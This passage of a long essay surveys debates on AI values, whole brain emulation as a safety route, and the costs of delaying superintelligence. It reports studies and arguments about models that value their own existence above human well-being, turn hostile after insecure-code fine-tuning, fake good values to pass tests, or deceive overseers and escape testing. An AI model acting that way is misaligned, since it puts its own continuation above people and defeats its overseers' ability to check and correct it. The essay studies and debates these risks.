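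They then tried to explain all the answers by giving each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much the utility varies. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If no set of utilities fits the answers well, the model has no consistent preferences.

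The fit improved as models became larger. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A model that chose between each pair at random would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three options. The largest models produced one in fewer than 1%.

This result counts against Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction that goals would fade away in more intelligent minds, though a preference on a questionnaire may not be a goal in Bostrom's sense. It also doesn't support the view that intelligence improves values. Greater intelligence made the models' preferences more consistent, but consistent preferences can still be selfish. Mazeika and colleagues found cases where models valued their own existence above human well-being, despite their developers' efforts to control them.

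The study also offers evidence for the optimists. When the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, its political bias fell, including in situations that weren't part of the training. So developers could change a model's values once they had measured them. The study's main limitation is that the models were only answering "A" or "B", and they may choose differently when carrying out a task.

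Betley and colleagues (2025) showed how easily training can change values by accident. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they took well-behaved models and trained them further on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also became toxic in conversations unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, which gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions.

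Two comparisons help to explain this. Training on secure code didn't have the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. One plausible explanation is that the models inferred from the examples what sort of assistant would secretly give people dangerous code, and behaved like that assistant on other tasks too.

Safety advocates can fairly say that a small fault in the training data corrupted the models' behaviour in general. But the experiment suggests that a model's values are connected, which could support the optimists' case. If bad behaviour spreads from one subject to others, good behaviour might too, and developers wouldn't have to teach every human value separately. The citizen-assembly result is some evidence for that.

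Good results from a newer model don't settle whether intelligence by itself brings better values. John Clark, who had argued with Bostrom in 1998, endorsed Goertzel's reply to the book. In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Clark (2025) added that Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most powerful coding agent in the world and the model with the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour. If Clark is right, ability and good behaviour had improved together. But Anthropic had been working on both, so the improvement is better evidence for the effect of training than for the effect of intelligence alone.

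### Why tests on present models can't settle the question

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. The three have a stake in the debate, since they work at the AI company Mechanize and, as they noted, critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. But they have a point. If safety advocates treat every bad result as a warning and every good one as a possible deception, no experiment could change their minds.

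Good results should count for something today, because current models are probably not perfect at pretending. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have good values or to be faking them. A good model passes each test 99% of the time and a fake one 60%. If the model passes ten independent tests, the odds that it is good are

(0.99 / 0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 150 to 1.

A superintelligence that was faking could presumably pass as often as a good one. The odds would then be

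(0.99 / 0.99)¹⁰ = 1 to 1,

which is where the testers started, and ten thousand tests would be no more use than ten. Safety advocates can therefore accept today's good results and still doubt that similar results would mean much later.

Bad results from current models are also hard to extrapolate to more intelligent systems. Some current models may behave badly because they misunderstand what people want, and a more intelligent system would make fewer such mistakes. No current model has been in a position to take everything from people at almost no risk, so nobody has seen what any of them would do in that position.

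Researchers might learn more by examining the inside of a model. Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models represent the value of outcomes internally, as well as expressing preferences in their answers. If people could read these representations reliably, an AI would find it much harder to deceive them by giving the right answers. The method might no longer work on a superintelligence that could redesign itself.

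## Would emulated human minds be a safer route than built ones?

Extropians first valued uploading as a way to escape death. Some people later proposed it as a way to reduce AI risk, because they had begun to doubt that anyone could give a machine good values, and an emulated person would already have some. If a kind and careful woman let engineers emulate her brain, the emulation should also be kind and careful, and the engineers would not have to define kindness.

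In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon said of emulated human minds, "They have our values." She did not think emulation could replace AI for good, since emulated researchers could design an AI faster than human ones, but she thought they might do it more carefully. By her count, the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. A project with that lead and emulated researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast as people would have 4,000 years of thinking time to make AI safe.

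This plan needs an emulation that works like the woman's brain in every way that affects her conduct, for as long as the emulation has the power to do harm. Whether the emulation would be the same person matters a great deal to her, but the plan does not depend on it, because a new person with the same conscience and abilities would do the job equally well.

### Hanson's upload economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, an article in *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if uploading arrived before human-level AI. After nine years in AI research, he suspected that designing a mind was harder than copying one. Programmers can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding how the software works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers might model each small part of a brain, and the connections between the parts, without knowing how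 the whole brain thinks.

The consequences follow from cheap copying:

1. A human worker needs years of care and training, but a copy of a trained upload can start work immediately.
2. An upload who works as a contract lawyer considers making a copy. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living, even after repaying a loan for its hardware.
3. She and her copies keep copying until wages fall to the lowest level they will accept. Even a few such uploads are enough to bring down the wages of every contract lawyer.
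4. The number of uploads grows as fast as factories can build brains for them and investors will lend the money.
5. Uploads who refuse to copy themselves, or who demand high wages, become a shrinking minority. The population comes to consist mostly of copies of the few people most willing to live that way.

Suppose running a copy of a lawyer costs $20,000 a year in computing, and the copy would be content with another $10,000 to spend. If contract lawyers earn $100,000, making a copy is an excellent investment, and it remains worthwhile until the wage falls to about $30,000. Human lawyers who can't live on that have to find other work, and uploads may soon be competing for that too.

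Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because some comforts make workers more productive. But he thought selection would remove the "frills" that didn't pay for themselves. He thought selection would also change attitudes to death. A copy that ran out of money might lose its computer, and uploads who regarded this as no worse than forgetting a drunken party would do best.

Hanson nevertheless thought almost everyone could gain. Total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares in the new economy could stop working and still get richer. He advised readers to invest in mutual funds and consider selling part of their future wages. This advice is of little help to people without savings, and Hanson admitted that political systems often fail to compensate the losers. He still opposed delay, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. The first uploads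 could then copy themselves and speed up even more quickly, leaving less room for latecomers.

His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, expanded the article into a detailed description of a society of emulations, or "ems", including their cities, friendships and politics. Most ems would be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy would double every month or so. Ems would often copy themselves for a task lasting a few hours, after which the copy would end or retire.

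In a talk about the book, also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson explained why he thought hand-written AI might take much longer than emulation. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their field had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Language models have made this estimate look far too long, which casts doubt on the assumption that emulation would come first.

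Hanson's economics also poses a serious problem for anyone who wants emulations for safety. In the long run, the values that matter would be those that survived competition, and the kind and careful woman's values might not be among them. She might refuse to make a copy that would live in poverty, and other people's copies would soon outnumber her. To keep her values in charge, someone would have to restrict copying, and Hanson thought people might copy secretly anyway.

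### A thousand uploads or one Sysop

Members of the extropians' list also argued about whether to trust uploads more than AI. Den Otter, who wanted people to enhance themselves before anyone built a powerful AI, hoped to gather a group and upload them all at the same time, presumably to stop any one of them from getting ahead.

In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed an AI he called a "Sysop Mind", after the system operator who runs a computer network. The Sysop would let den Otter upload and improve himself but prevent him from harming others. To do so, it would have to stay more intelligent than him, and it would probably let him act on the outside world only through an interface it controlled. Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel restrictive, since den Otter could still do anything that didn't conflict with the Sysop's goals.

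Den Otter usually objected that every mind needs to survive and would therefore see other minds as competitors for resources. Yudkowsky replied that a mind can want to survive without wanting to own everything. If one of its goals was to give all humans the chance to flourish, destroying them would defeat that goal. This is correct only if the AI really has that goal, and Yudkowsky later came to see giving an AI such a goal as the main difficulty. Even in 2000 he admitted a "significant probability" that something would override the Sysop's instructions.

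He also accused den Otter of prejudice against AIs. He thought human and artificial minds lay on a continuum, so if a human could do a job, people could build an AI to do it too. That may be true in principle, but it doesn't show that people would know how to build one, just as being able to raise an honest child doesn't mean a parent could write a program for honesty.

Yudkowsky thought that building an AI with Sysop instructions before 2015 was "a realistic possibility", but that uploading a thousand people together by then was not. Nobody had done either by 2015.

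### What would count as an emulation?

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) tried to turn this kind of speculation into a research plan. The plan grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford of specialists in brain scanning, computing and neurobiology. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to identify the plan's untested assumptions and propose experiments that could prove them wrong, an approach they took from Nick Szabo, another contributor to extropian discussions.

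Like Hanson, they thought that engineers might not need to understand the whole brain. A complete database of its parts and the rules by which each part changes might be enough. They distinguished an emulation from a simulation with a simple model. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a brain at time *t*, *I* its input and *O*(*t*) its output. Then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

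The rule *f* determines how the brain changes from one moment to the next, and *g* determines what it does. A computer model simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule is also equivalent to *f*. Because brains are noisy, Sandberg and Bostrom required an emulation only to stay within the range of things the original might have done.

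*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating one with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well. But if a friend asked about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, the model would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or find that it had no such memory.

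A simulation can therefore pass many tests for the wrong reasons, just as an AI can behave well in training without having good values. Emulation has a safety advantage only if *f* is right, including in situations nobody has tested.

### Ways the plan could go wrong

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* argues that the research might produce dangerous AI before it produces an emulated person, although its author would welcome a true human emulation. The author wrote that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be "quite bad". Long before anyone could emulate a person, scientists might learn how groups of neurons acquire new ideas, and AI companies could use the discovery in systems with nothing else human about them. Sandberg and Bostrom had themselves listed AI and pattern recognition among the uses for partial results.

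Researchers would also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. If they don't know how a certain type of neuron changes over a day, they could train an artificial substitute until the whole system performs well. The result might be just like a human for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else. Each such substitute makes the emulation more useful but no more human, which weakens the reason for trusting it.

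According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because copying a brain doesn't necessarily require understanding its algorithms. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* agreed with much of the post but defended connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. He was especially interested in the few thousand groups of neurons that he thought produced innate drives, such as the wish for company. Scientists characterise about ten of these groups a year, so characterising them all at that rate would take centuries. Knowing how brains produce compassion might help people give it to an AI without showing anyone how to make the AI more intelligent.

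The danger from partial results also looks smaller now than it would have in 2008, because AI has advanced so quickly without them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The author made this estimate with the help of an AI model and called the calculations rough.

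Even a perfect emulation would be vulnerable to whoever controlled its computer. Hanson warned that if thieves stole one copy of an upload, millions of copies might be "tortured into working as slaves", with no injuries to serve as evidence. Salamon pointed out that an employer could save an emulated worker at a moment of peak productivity and restore that version whenever the worker's mood changed. A dictator could use the same method to stop an emulation from changing its mind. Its original good character would then offer little protection, because its actions would depend on the dictator's values.

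Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger depends largely on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, emulation looks comparatively safe, and open research would make it safer. But if attackers can easily steal computing time, emulation could upset the balance of power between countries, and open research might increase the danger.

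They also thought, with less confidence, that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Like Hanson, they preferred emulation to come sooner, when slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This is a good reason to hurry only if hurrying doesn't make scanning less careful or security weaker.

Finally, an emulation with human values could still be dangerous. Humans committed all of history's atrocities without being able to copy themselves or think a hundred times as fast as their opponents. An emulation running at that speed might also feel little connection with ordinary people, who would seem to take ten minutes to finish a sentence. Emulating a good person would help, but nobody has seen how a good person behaves with that much power.

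### What scientists can map, record and run

Neuroscientists have made real progress since the 2008 roadmap, mostly with small animals. Most of the figures here come from Zanichelli and colleagues:

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*, 302 neurons) | About ten complete nervous systems | About half the neurons | Basic movement in a simulated body |
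| Larval zebrafish | Several whole brains imaged, with tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
| Fruit fly | Complete brains of both sexes, with over 100,000 neurons each | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict some responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons in the cortex | Detailed models of cortical circuits, with much of the wiring inferred |
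| Human | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Small samples in hospital patients | Very large simulations with simplified neurons |

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) concludes that the main obstacle to brain emulation is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than computers or algorithms. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling their signals apart. Recordings of wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare. Most wiring maps leave out the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts, and most models omit the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole brain regions behave.

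The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. A mouse brain, which no one has fully mapped yet, is a more realistic next step. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cited a 2023 estimate that photographing all 70 million of a mouse's neurons would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. The second figure is probably too high now, because AI has since made the tracing much more accurate.

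A wiring diagram alone isn't enough to emulate a brain. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* suggests a test for a simulated worm: it should respond as a real worm does to being poked or to light, and its behavior shouldn't drift further from a real worm's over time. Scientists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for almost forty years and still can't build a simulation that passes. The most advanced worm model can crawl but can't learn, because its synapses never change.

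In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, seemed to have achieved much more. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* described a model with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses connected to a virtual body. According to Carboncopies, the chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, and the claim received millions of views.

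Neuroscientists soon objected. Eon's explanation showed that the company had combined existing models of a fly's brain and body, and *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's criticism, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

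Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem. They connected a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination until the worm's brain could control the fly, as The Transmitter reported in *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Worms have no legs, so the ability to use six of them must have come from the training rather than the wiring. A virtual fly that walks convincingly is therefore weak evidence that its brain model works like a fly's brain.

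The same problem would be far more dangerous with a human. Engineers could train an inaccurate emulation to speak and behave like the original person, and it might convince her family. If the parts that produced her conscience were wrong, the engineers might not discover this until the emulation had to make a decision unlike any in its training.

Learning is the hardest part of an emulation to check. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that a brain changes its synapses over minutes, days and weeks, through chemistry that scientists understand much less well than the electrical signals. Drugs and lost sleep can noticeably alter memory and mood, so small errors in the emulated chemistry might do the same. An emulation could therefore seem accurate during an hour's conversation but become a different sort of person within a month.

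### A hundred paranoid uploads

Yudkowsky now trusts emulated humans more than any AI that people might build. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the January debate with More, Sandberg and Vita-More, describes his suggestion that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads could modify one of the group, watch what happened, and proceed only if the change seemed safe. By repeating this, they might eventually become superintelligent, or at least intelligent enough to work out how to build a safe AI.

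He argued that many humans start out friendly and that people could tell whether they had really made one smarter. Teaching a weak AI to say the right things gives no such assurance about what it will do later. This is close to the distinction he had dismissed as prejudice when den Otter made it in 2000.

A group has a safeguard that a single upload wouldn't have, since 99 unmodified people could object if the hundredth became cruel or strange. This safeguard works best against sudden changes. If each modification shifted someone's values slightly, and the others adopted it because it seemed harmless, the whole group's values could change a lot without anyone noticing. The group could keep some members unmodified for comparison, but they would find it harder to judge the others as the others became much cleverer than them. The uploads would also need protection from outsiders who wanted to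 copy, edit or hurry them.

The practical difficulties are larger. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a central estimate of 20,000 advanced AI chips to run one human emulation. A hundred emulations would need 2 million chips, about 5% of the 40 million that the author expected to exist worldwide by the end of 2026. Each emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run, or $4 million an hour for all hundred. They could probably think at most about five times as fast as humans, because so many chips have to exchange signals at every step. At that speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's example would give them 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000.

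Emulated minds would probably also arrive too late. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and their systems already do some of the research themselves. If human-level AI came first, it could speed up emulation, but engineers would still have to prepare tissue, grow neurons for experiments and test the method on mice. A 2026 estimate puts this work at about six months if everything goes extremely well, and more realistically over a year, during which the AI could be improving too.

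The plan therefore seems to need a long pause in AI development. Extra money for emulation now would do little to shorten the pause required. The same author expected $100 million to save about 0.3 months. Suppose that emulation takes 12 months and that the pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. Saving Δ months makes a difference only if the pause would have collapsed during those particular months. The chance of that is about

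*h* × Δ × e^(−12*h*),

which is highest when *h* is 1/12. For Δ = 0.3 it is then about 0.9%.

This estimate could be far too low if a much larger programme found a cheaper way to scan brains or learned the rules of memory sooner than expected. But nobody has yet emulated a worm that can learn, and Yudkowsky's plan requires emulating a hundred people.

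## What delay costs and what it buys

People would keep dying of age and disease during a pause long enough to develop human brain emulation. Max More counts those deaths among the harms of delay. Yudkowsky would accept them because he expects that going ahead without a pause would kill everyone. Who is right depends on how much safer a delay would make superintelligence, whose lives count, and what else might go wrong in the meantime.

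### The proactionary principle

More wrote the proactionary principle after an online summit the Extropy Institute held in 2004. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties include in some form. The strong version More quoted requires precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also requires the activity's supporters to prove it is safe. More complained that people who follow this rule imagine the worst about a new technology but assume that going without it does no harm. He thought the precautionary principle would have deprived the world of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

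His first version had seven rules, which come to roughly this:

1. Anyone who proposes a restriction has to show that it is justified.
2. Judge risks by the available science rather than by popular fears.
3. Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
4. Treat risks from technology and from nature alike, and count the benefits of technology in full.
5. Estimate what people lose by giving up a technology, including the risks of whatever they use instead.
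6. Restrict an activity only if serious harm is reasonably likely, allow for people's ability to adapt, and keep the restriction in proportion.
7. When choosing between restrictions, put human life first. Give priority to immediate threats over distant ones, to more certain threats over less certain ones, and to irreversible harm over temporary harm.

In July 2005, More added a rule that every decision should have a review date. By November he had added another about respecting people's different values and letting them make their own trade-offs where possible.

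The rules conflict on superintelligence. Human extinction ranks near the top of the list because it would be irreversible, but near the bottom because it is uncertain and hypothetical. Under the seventh rule, people should also choose the measure with the highest expected value. A 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die worldwide in a year. Someone who put proven threats first could therefore ignore the larger expected loss.

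The philosopher Huw Price proposed a better rule for such cases in *Big bang, low bar* (2023): the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. Max More could accept this without changing his position much, since his sixth rule already makes restrictions depend on severity as well as probability. But he would have to stop ranking threats last because they are hypothetical.

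### Liability, and how to combine risks

More applied the principle to AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. The futurist David Wood thought it offered readers only two choices, to stop AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) compared the future to fertile land beyond a dangerous river. Travellers can look for a safer crossing or build a bridge instead of turning back or plunging in.

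In a comment on Wood's post, More replied that he had never wanted speed without safety measures. His essay proposed several measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He wanted to hold both the makers and the users of AI responsible through existing liability law, product recalls, property and contract law, and insurance. He pointed out that if he had wanted AI as fast as possible, he would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability.

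He opposed a central department of AI. He thought such agencies were nearly always harmful, because their officials have poor incentives and the industry they regulate may come to control them. His example was nuclear regulation in the United States.

Liability encourages care when a company expects to be around to pay. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar who supports using liability against AI risk, explained that nobody can sue after human extinction or a disaster that destroys the courts. Even an accident that killed a million people would lead to damages too large for any company to pay or any insurer to cover. A company that risks such an accident therefore wouldn't have to pay for all the harm it might cause.

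Hanson tried to make the law work earlier by increasing the damages when an AI's smaller harms involve warning signs, such as fighting its owners for control or stealing from other people. In a comment that Hanson added to *Foom Liability*, Yudkowsky said he could see this "actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide. More would find that condition hard to accept, because he doesn't want a body powerful enough to enforce anything worldwide. The scheme also depends on dangerous AIs causing smaller harms first, which a patient and deceptive AI might avoid.

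Wood's most important objection was about probability. More had quoted a list by the writer Rohit Krishnan of eight things that would all have to be true of an AI before it could cause catastrophe. It would need real intelligence, goals of its own and the ability to act in the world, and it would have to be uncontrollable, unique, self-improving, deceptive and alien in its morality. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all eight is

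0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%.

Wood answered that there are many routes to disaster. Someone might hack an AI or configure it badly, its design might have a flaw, or several AIs might interact in a way nobody expected. These chances add up, so if there were ten independent routes, each with a 0.4% chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 4%.

Each calculation is valid for a different question. Multiplying gives the chance that a story requiring every condition comes true, and adding gives the approximate chance that at least one of several stories does. But Krishnan's conditions are not independent, since an AI that can improve itself is more likely to be hard to control. Some may also be unnecessary. For example, an AI wouldn't have to be unique to be dangerous. The result also depends heavily on the guesses. If each condition has an 80% chance instead of 50%, the chance of all eight rises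 from 0.4% to 17%.

More conceded part of the point. He said he had been uneasy about multiplying, and had ended up presenting his list as obstacles to disaster rather than numbers to multiply. He agreed that Wood's additive approach made "a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks, but still thought a list of obstacles was mostly the right way to assess the scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone.

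They still disagreed more about regulation. Like Bostrom in 2002, Wood distinguished between "harm", meaning failures that people can learn from, and global "ruin", and he wanted stricter rules about ruin. More said that Wood's suggestions, such as studying where past regulation had worked, did not conflict with his own, but that real agencies don't behave as reformers hope. Wood's distinction is sound, but it does not show that an agency could tell in advance which kind of failure a new AI might cause.

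### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky discussed these issues at an online event run by the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, advertised an unscripted conversation between "four longtime friends". An edited video appeared on YouTube later that month. The Stellar Moments summary is unsigned, and Prisco described himself in his Mindplex review as "firmly and unapologetically in the hardline pro-AI camp".

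More argued that anyone who counts the risk of building advanced AI must also count the risk of not building it, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI might be able to prevent that. He also thought that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI everywhere, and he regarded such a regime as an existential threat to freedom.

Max More found Yudkowsky's scenarios good storytelling but not proof. He asked why many AIs, trained differently and under different pressures, would all turn against people rather than make trade-offs or stop once they had enough of what they wanted. Yudkowsky answered that "something with a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you" would treat you much as an AI with one objective would. Bill Gates wants many things, he said, but he isn't going to give you a billion dollars. That is a good answer to the hope that complicated goals will make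 an AI kind, but not to the possibility that rival AIs would restrain each other.

More also asked whether the danger came specifically from today's language models. Yudkowsky said it applied to any "black box", meaning a system whose makers don't understand how it works. He said that learning to read its thoughts would help only for a while, and compared this to playing a game against an alien whose mind you can read, but who is cleverer than you and getting cleverer. He had also lost much of his confidence in building a more transparent kind of AI, because people had handled the opaque kind so badly.

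Prisco replied in his report that people are black boxes too, and sometimes act in ways that horrify those who know them. This is true, but societies survive such surprises largely because no one person is strong enough to defeat everyone else.

Sandberg accepted that nobody could prove a messy system safe. He thought people might still be safe enough behind several layers of imperfect protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. If each of four layers independently stops 90% of dangerous failures, the share that gets through is

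0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01%.

After 10,000 dangerous failures, however, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had got through every layer. Sandberg conceded that the defence would eventually fail. The layers may also not be independent, because an AI that learns to deceive its overseers could pass several of them with the same trick. The method is therefore more convincing as a defence against accidents than against an intelligent opponent looking for weaknesses.

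Sandberg suggested that different technologies need different defences. Nuclear weapons require control from the top, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep computer viruses in check without it, and AI might be somewhere in between. He was more immediately worried about people using AI to make biological weapons. According to the summary, he said he had nearly made one himself with a language model's help, and that a biosecurity researcher who had dismissed the story turned pale when he mentioned another paper he had been reading. One anecdote is weak evidence of how much the model contributed. But if the danger is real, a ban on building more powerful AI would not remove it, because models that can give this help already exist.

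Vita-More proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people would also take account of what AIs prefer. She thought that an AI's ability to express preferences might be enough to make its interests matter morally, even if it was not conscious. She compared the relationship to trade, where someone who takes every last dime soon has no partners. She also pointed out that the four speakers were good people who had known each other for decades, and that "we're not aligned". Yudkowsky noted that none of the four wanted humanity to die out, and said that they disagreed about predictions rather than values. He fears AIs whose differences with people go much deeper.

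Vita-More also asked Yudkowsky what to do about people who built AI despite an agreement not to. He imagined that the United States and China had agreed to a ban and North Korea broke it. The two powers would bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, because they would be "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". He would call it a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

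Sandberg didn't find this absurd, since treaties influence governments a great deal through long, dull documents that few people read. He thought monitoring was the harder problem, because countries need large plants to enrich uranium, while AI needs less equipment as it becomes more efficient.

This partly supports More's fear. A treaty that a few governments enforce by inspecting enormous data centres is not a global dictatorship, but the danger to freedom would grow the longer the ban lasted. Over decades, inspectors might have to watch smaller and smaller computers, and eventually ordinary people's.

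### How much safety a year has to buy

If the disagreement is about predictions, simple arithmetic can show which predictions matter most. Let *d* be the share of people who die each year, *r*₀ the risk that superintelligence kills everyone if somebody launches it now, and *r*₁ the risk if they wait a year. Out of *N* people, the expected number of deaths is

launch now: *r*₀*N*

wait a year: *dN* + *r*₁(*N* − *dN*).

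The two are equal when

*r*₀ − *r*₁ = *d*(1 − *r*₁).

About 62 million people out of 8.2 billion die each year, so *d* is 0.76%. When the remaining risk is small, a year's delay must reduce the risk of killing everyone by about 0.75 percentage points to break even. If the remaining risk were 50%, a reduction of 0.38 points would be enough, because half of the people an early launch was meant to save would have died anyway.

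The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Only people alive now count, and each death is equally bad.
- A successful superintelligence ends all deaths, and an unsuccessful one kills everyone.
- The death rate stays the same during the delay.
- The delay does no other good or harm, such as starting a war or preventing one.
- Nobody who dies during the delay can be revived later, from cryonic storage for instance.

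The assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths is too generous, since accidents and murders would probably continue. Suppose it prevented only half. Deaths can also be weighted by years of life lost instead of treated as equally bad. People who die this year are mostly old, so suppose saving them would give them 10 more years on average, while a catastrophe would take 40 years from the average person alive.

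| Assumptions | Reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| As above, with a small remaining risk | 0.76 points |
| Superintelligence prevents half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| Deaths count by years lost, at 10 years against 40 | 0.19 points |
| Both changes | 0.09 points |

Even if the superintelligence needed ten years to develop its treatments, launching it a year later would still delay every treatment by a year.

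None of this shows whether a year of research would reduce the risk by half a point, five points or nothing. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about current methods might expect little from a year, but he also thinks doom is close to certain, so a very small reduction would be enough to justify the wait. Someone like More, who thinks the risk of doom is small, might think a delay could remove very little risk. On the original assumptions, even eliminating a 0.5% risk would not justify waiting a year.

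### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Bostrom (2026) studied the same trade-off in a much more detailed model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during a dangerous operation but will certainly die without treatment. He rejected the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it with a risk *x* of immediate death for everyone increases life expectancy if

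(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure has limited relevance because the alternative in this model is never to build superintelligence, and Bostrom noted that Yudkowsky and Soares want to build it eventually. Bostrom therefore also calculated how long to wait while researchers made it safer. The best delay was usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk was very high and safety progress was slow. Intermediate rates of progress led to the longest delays, because very fast progress made a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress made it nearly pointless.

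These results assume a death rate that overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom used a constant rate of one in 40 a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 170,000 a day (about 62 million a year) that he gave in the same paper. The real rate is lower because much of the world's population is young, though it will rise among people alive today as they age.

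The difference can reverse the advice. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year's delay would then reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, the delay would need to reduce the risk by 2.05 points to break even, so people should launch immediately. At the present death rate, a reduction of only 0.62 points would be enough, and waiting would remain worthwhile for about ten years, until the risk had fallen to 7%. Deaths would rise as people aged, which would shorten the wait somewhat.

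Bostrom's most useful suggestion, which doesn't depend on the exact rate, is to develop a system capable of superhuman work fairly quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He called this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and it was the best plan in many of his scenarios. He expected safety research to progress fastest just after such a system existed, because researchers could then test the system itself. Developers could launch sooner if it passed its tests and wait longer if it failed them. The plan requires that the system can't escape or deceive its testers during the pause, which Yudkowsky doubts.

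He also found that with good treatments for ageing, people would lose less by waiting. If they knew that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence. Wood similarly argued that funding experiments to rejuvenate middle-aged mice could reduce the risk from AI, since people who saw another way to live longer would have less reason to hurry. Wood has an interest in this conclusion because he is an executive director of the foundation that runs the experiments, but it fits Bostrom's model well.

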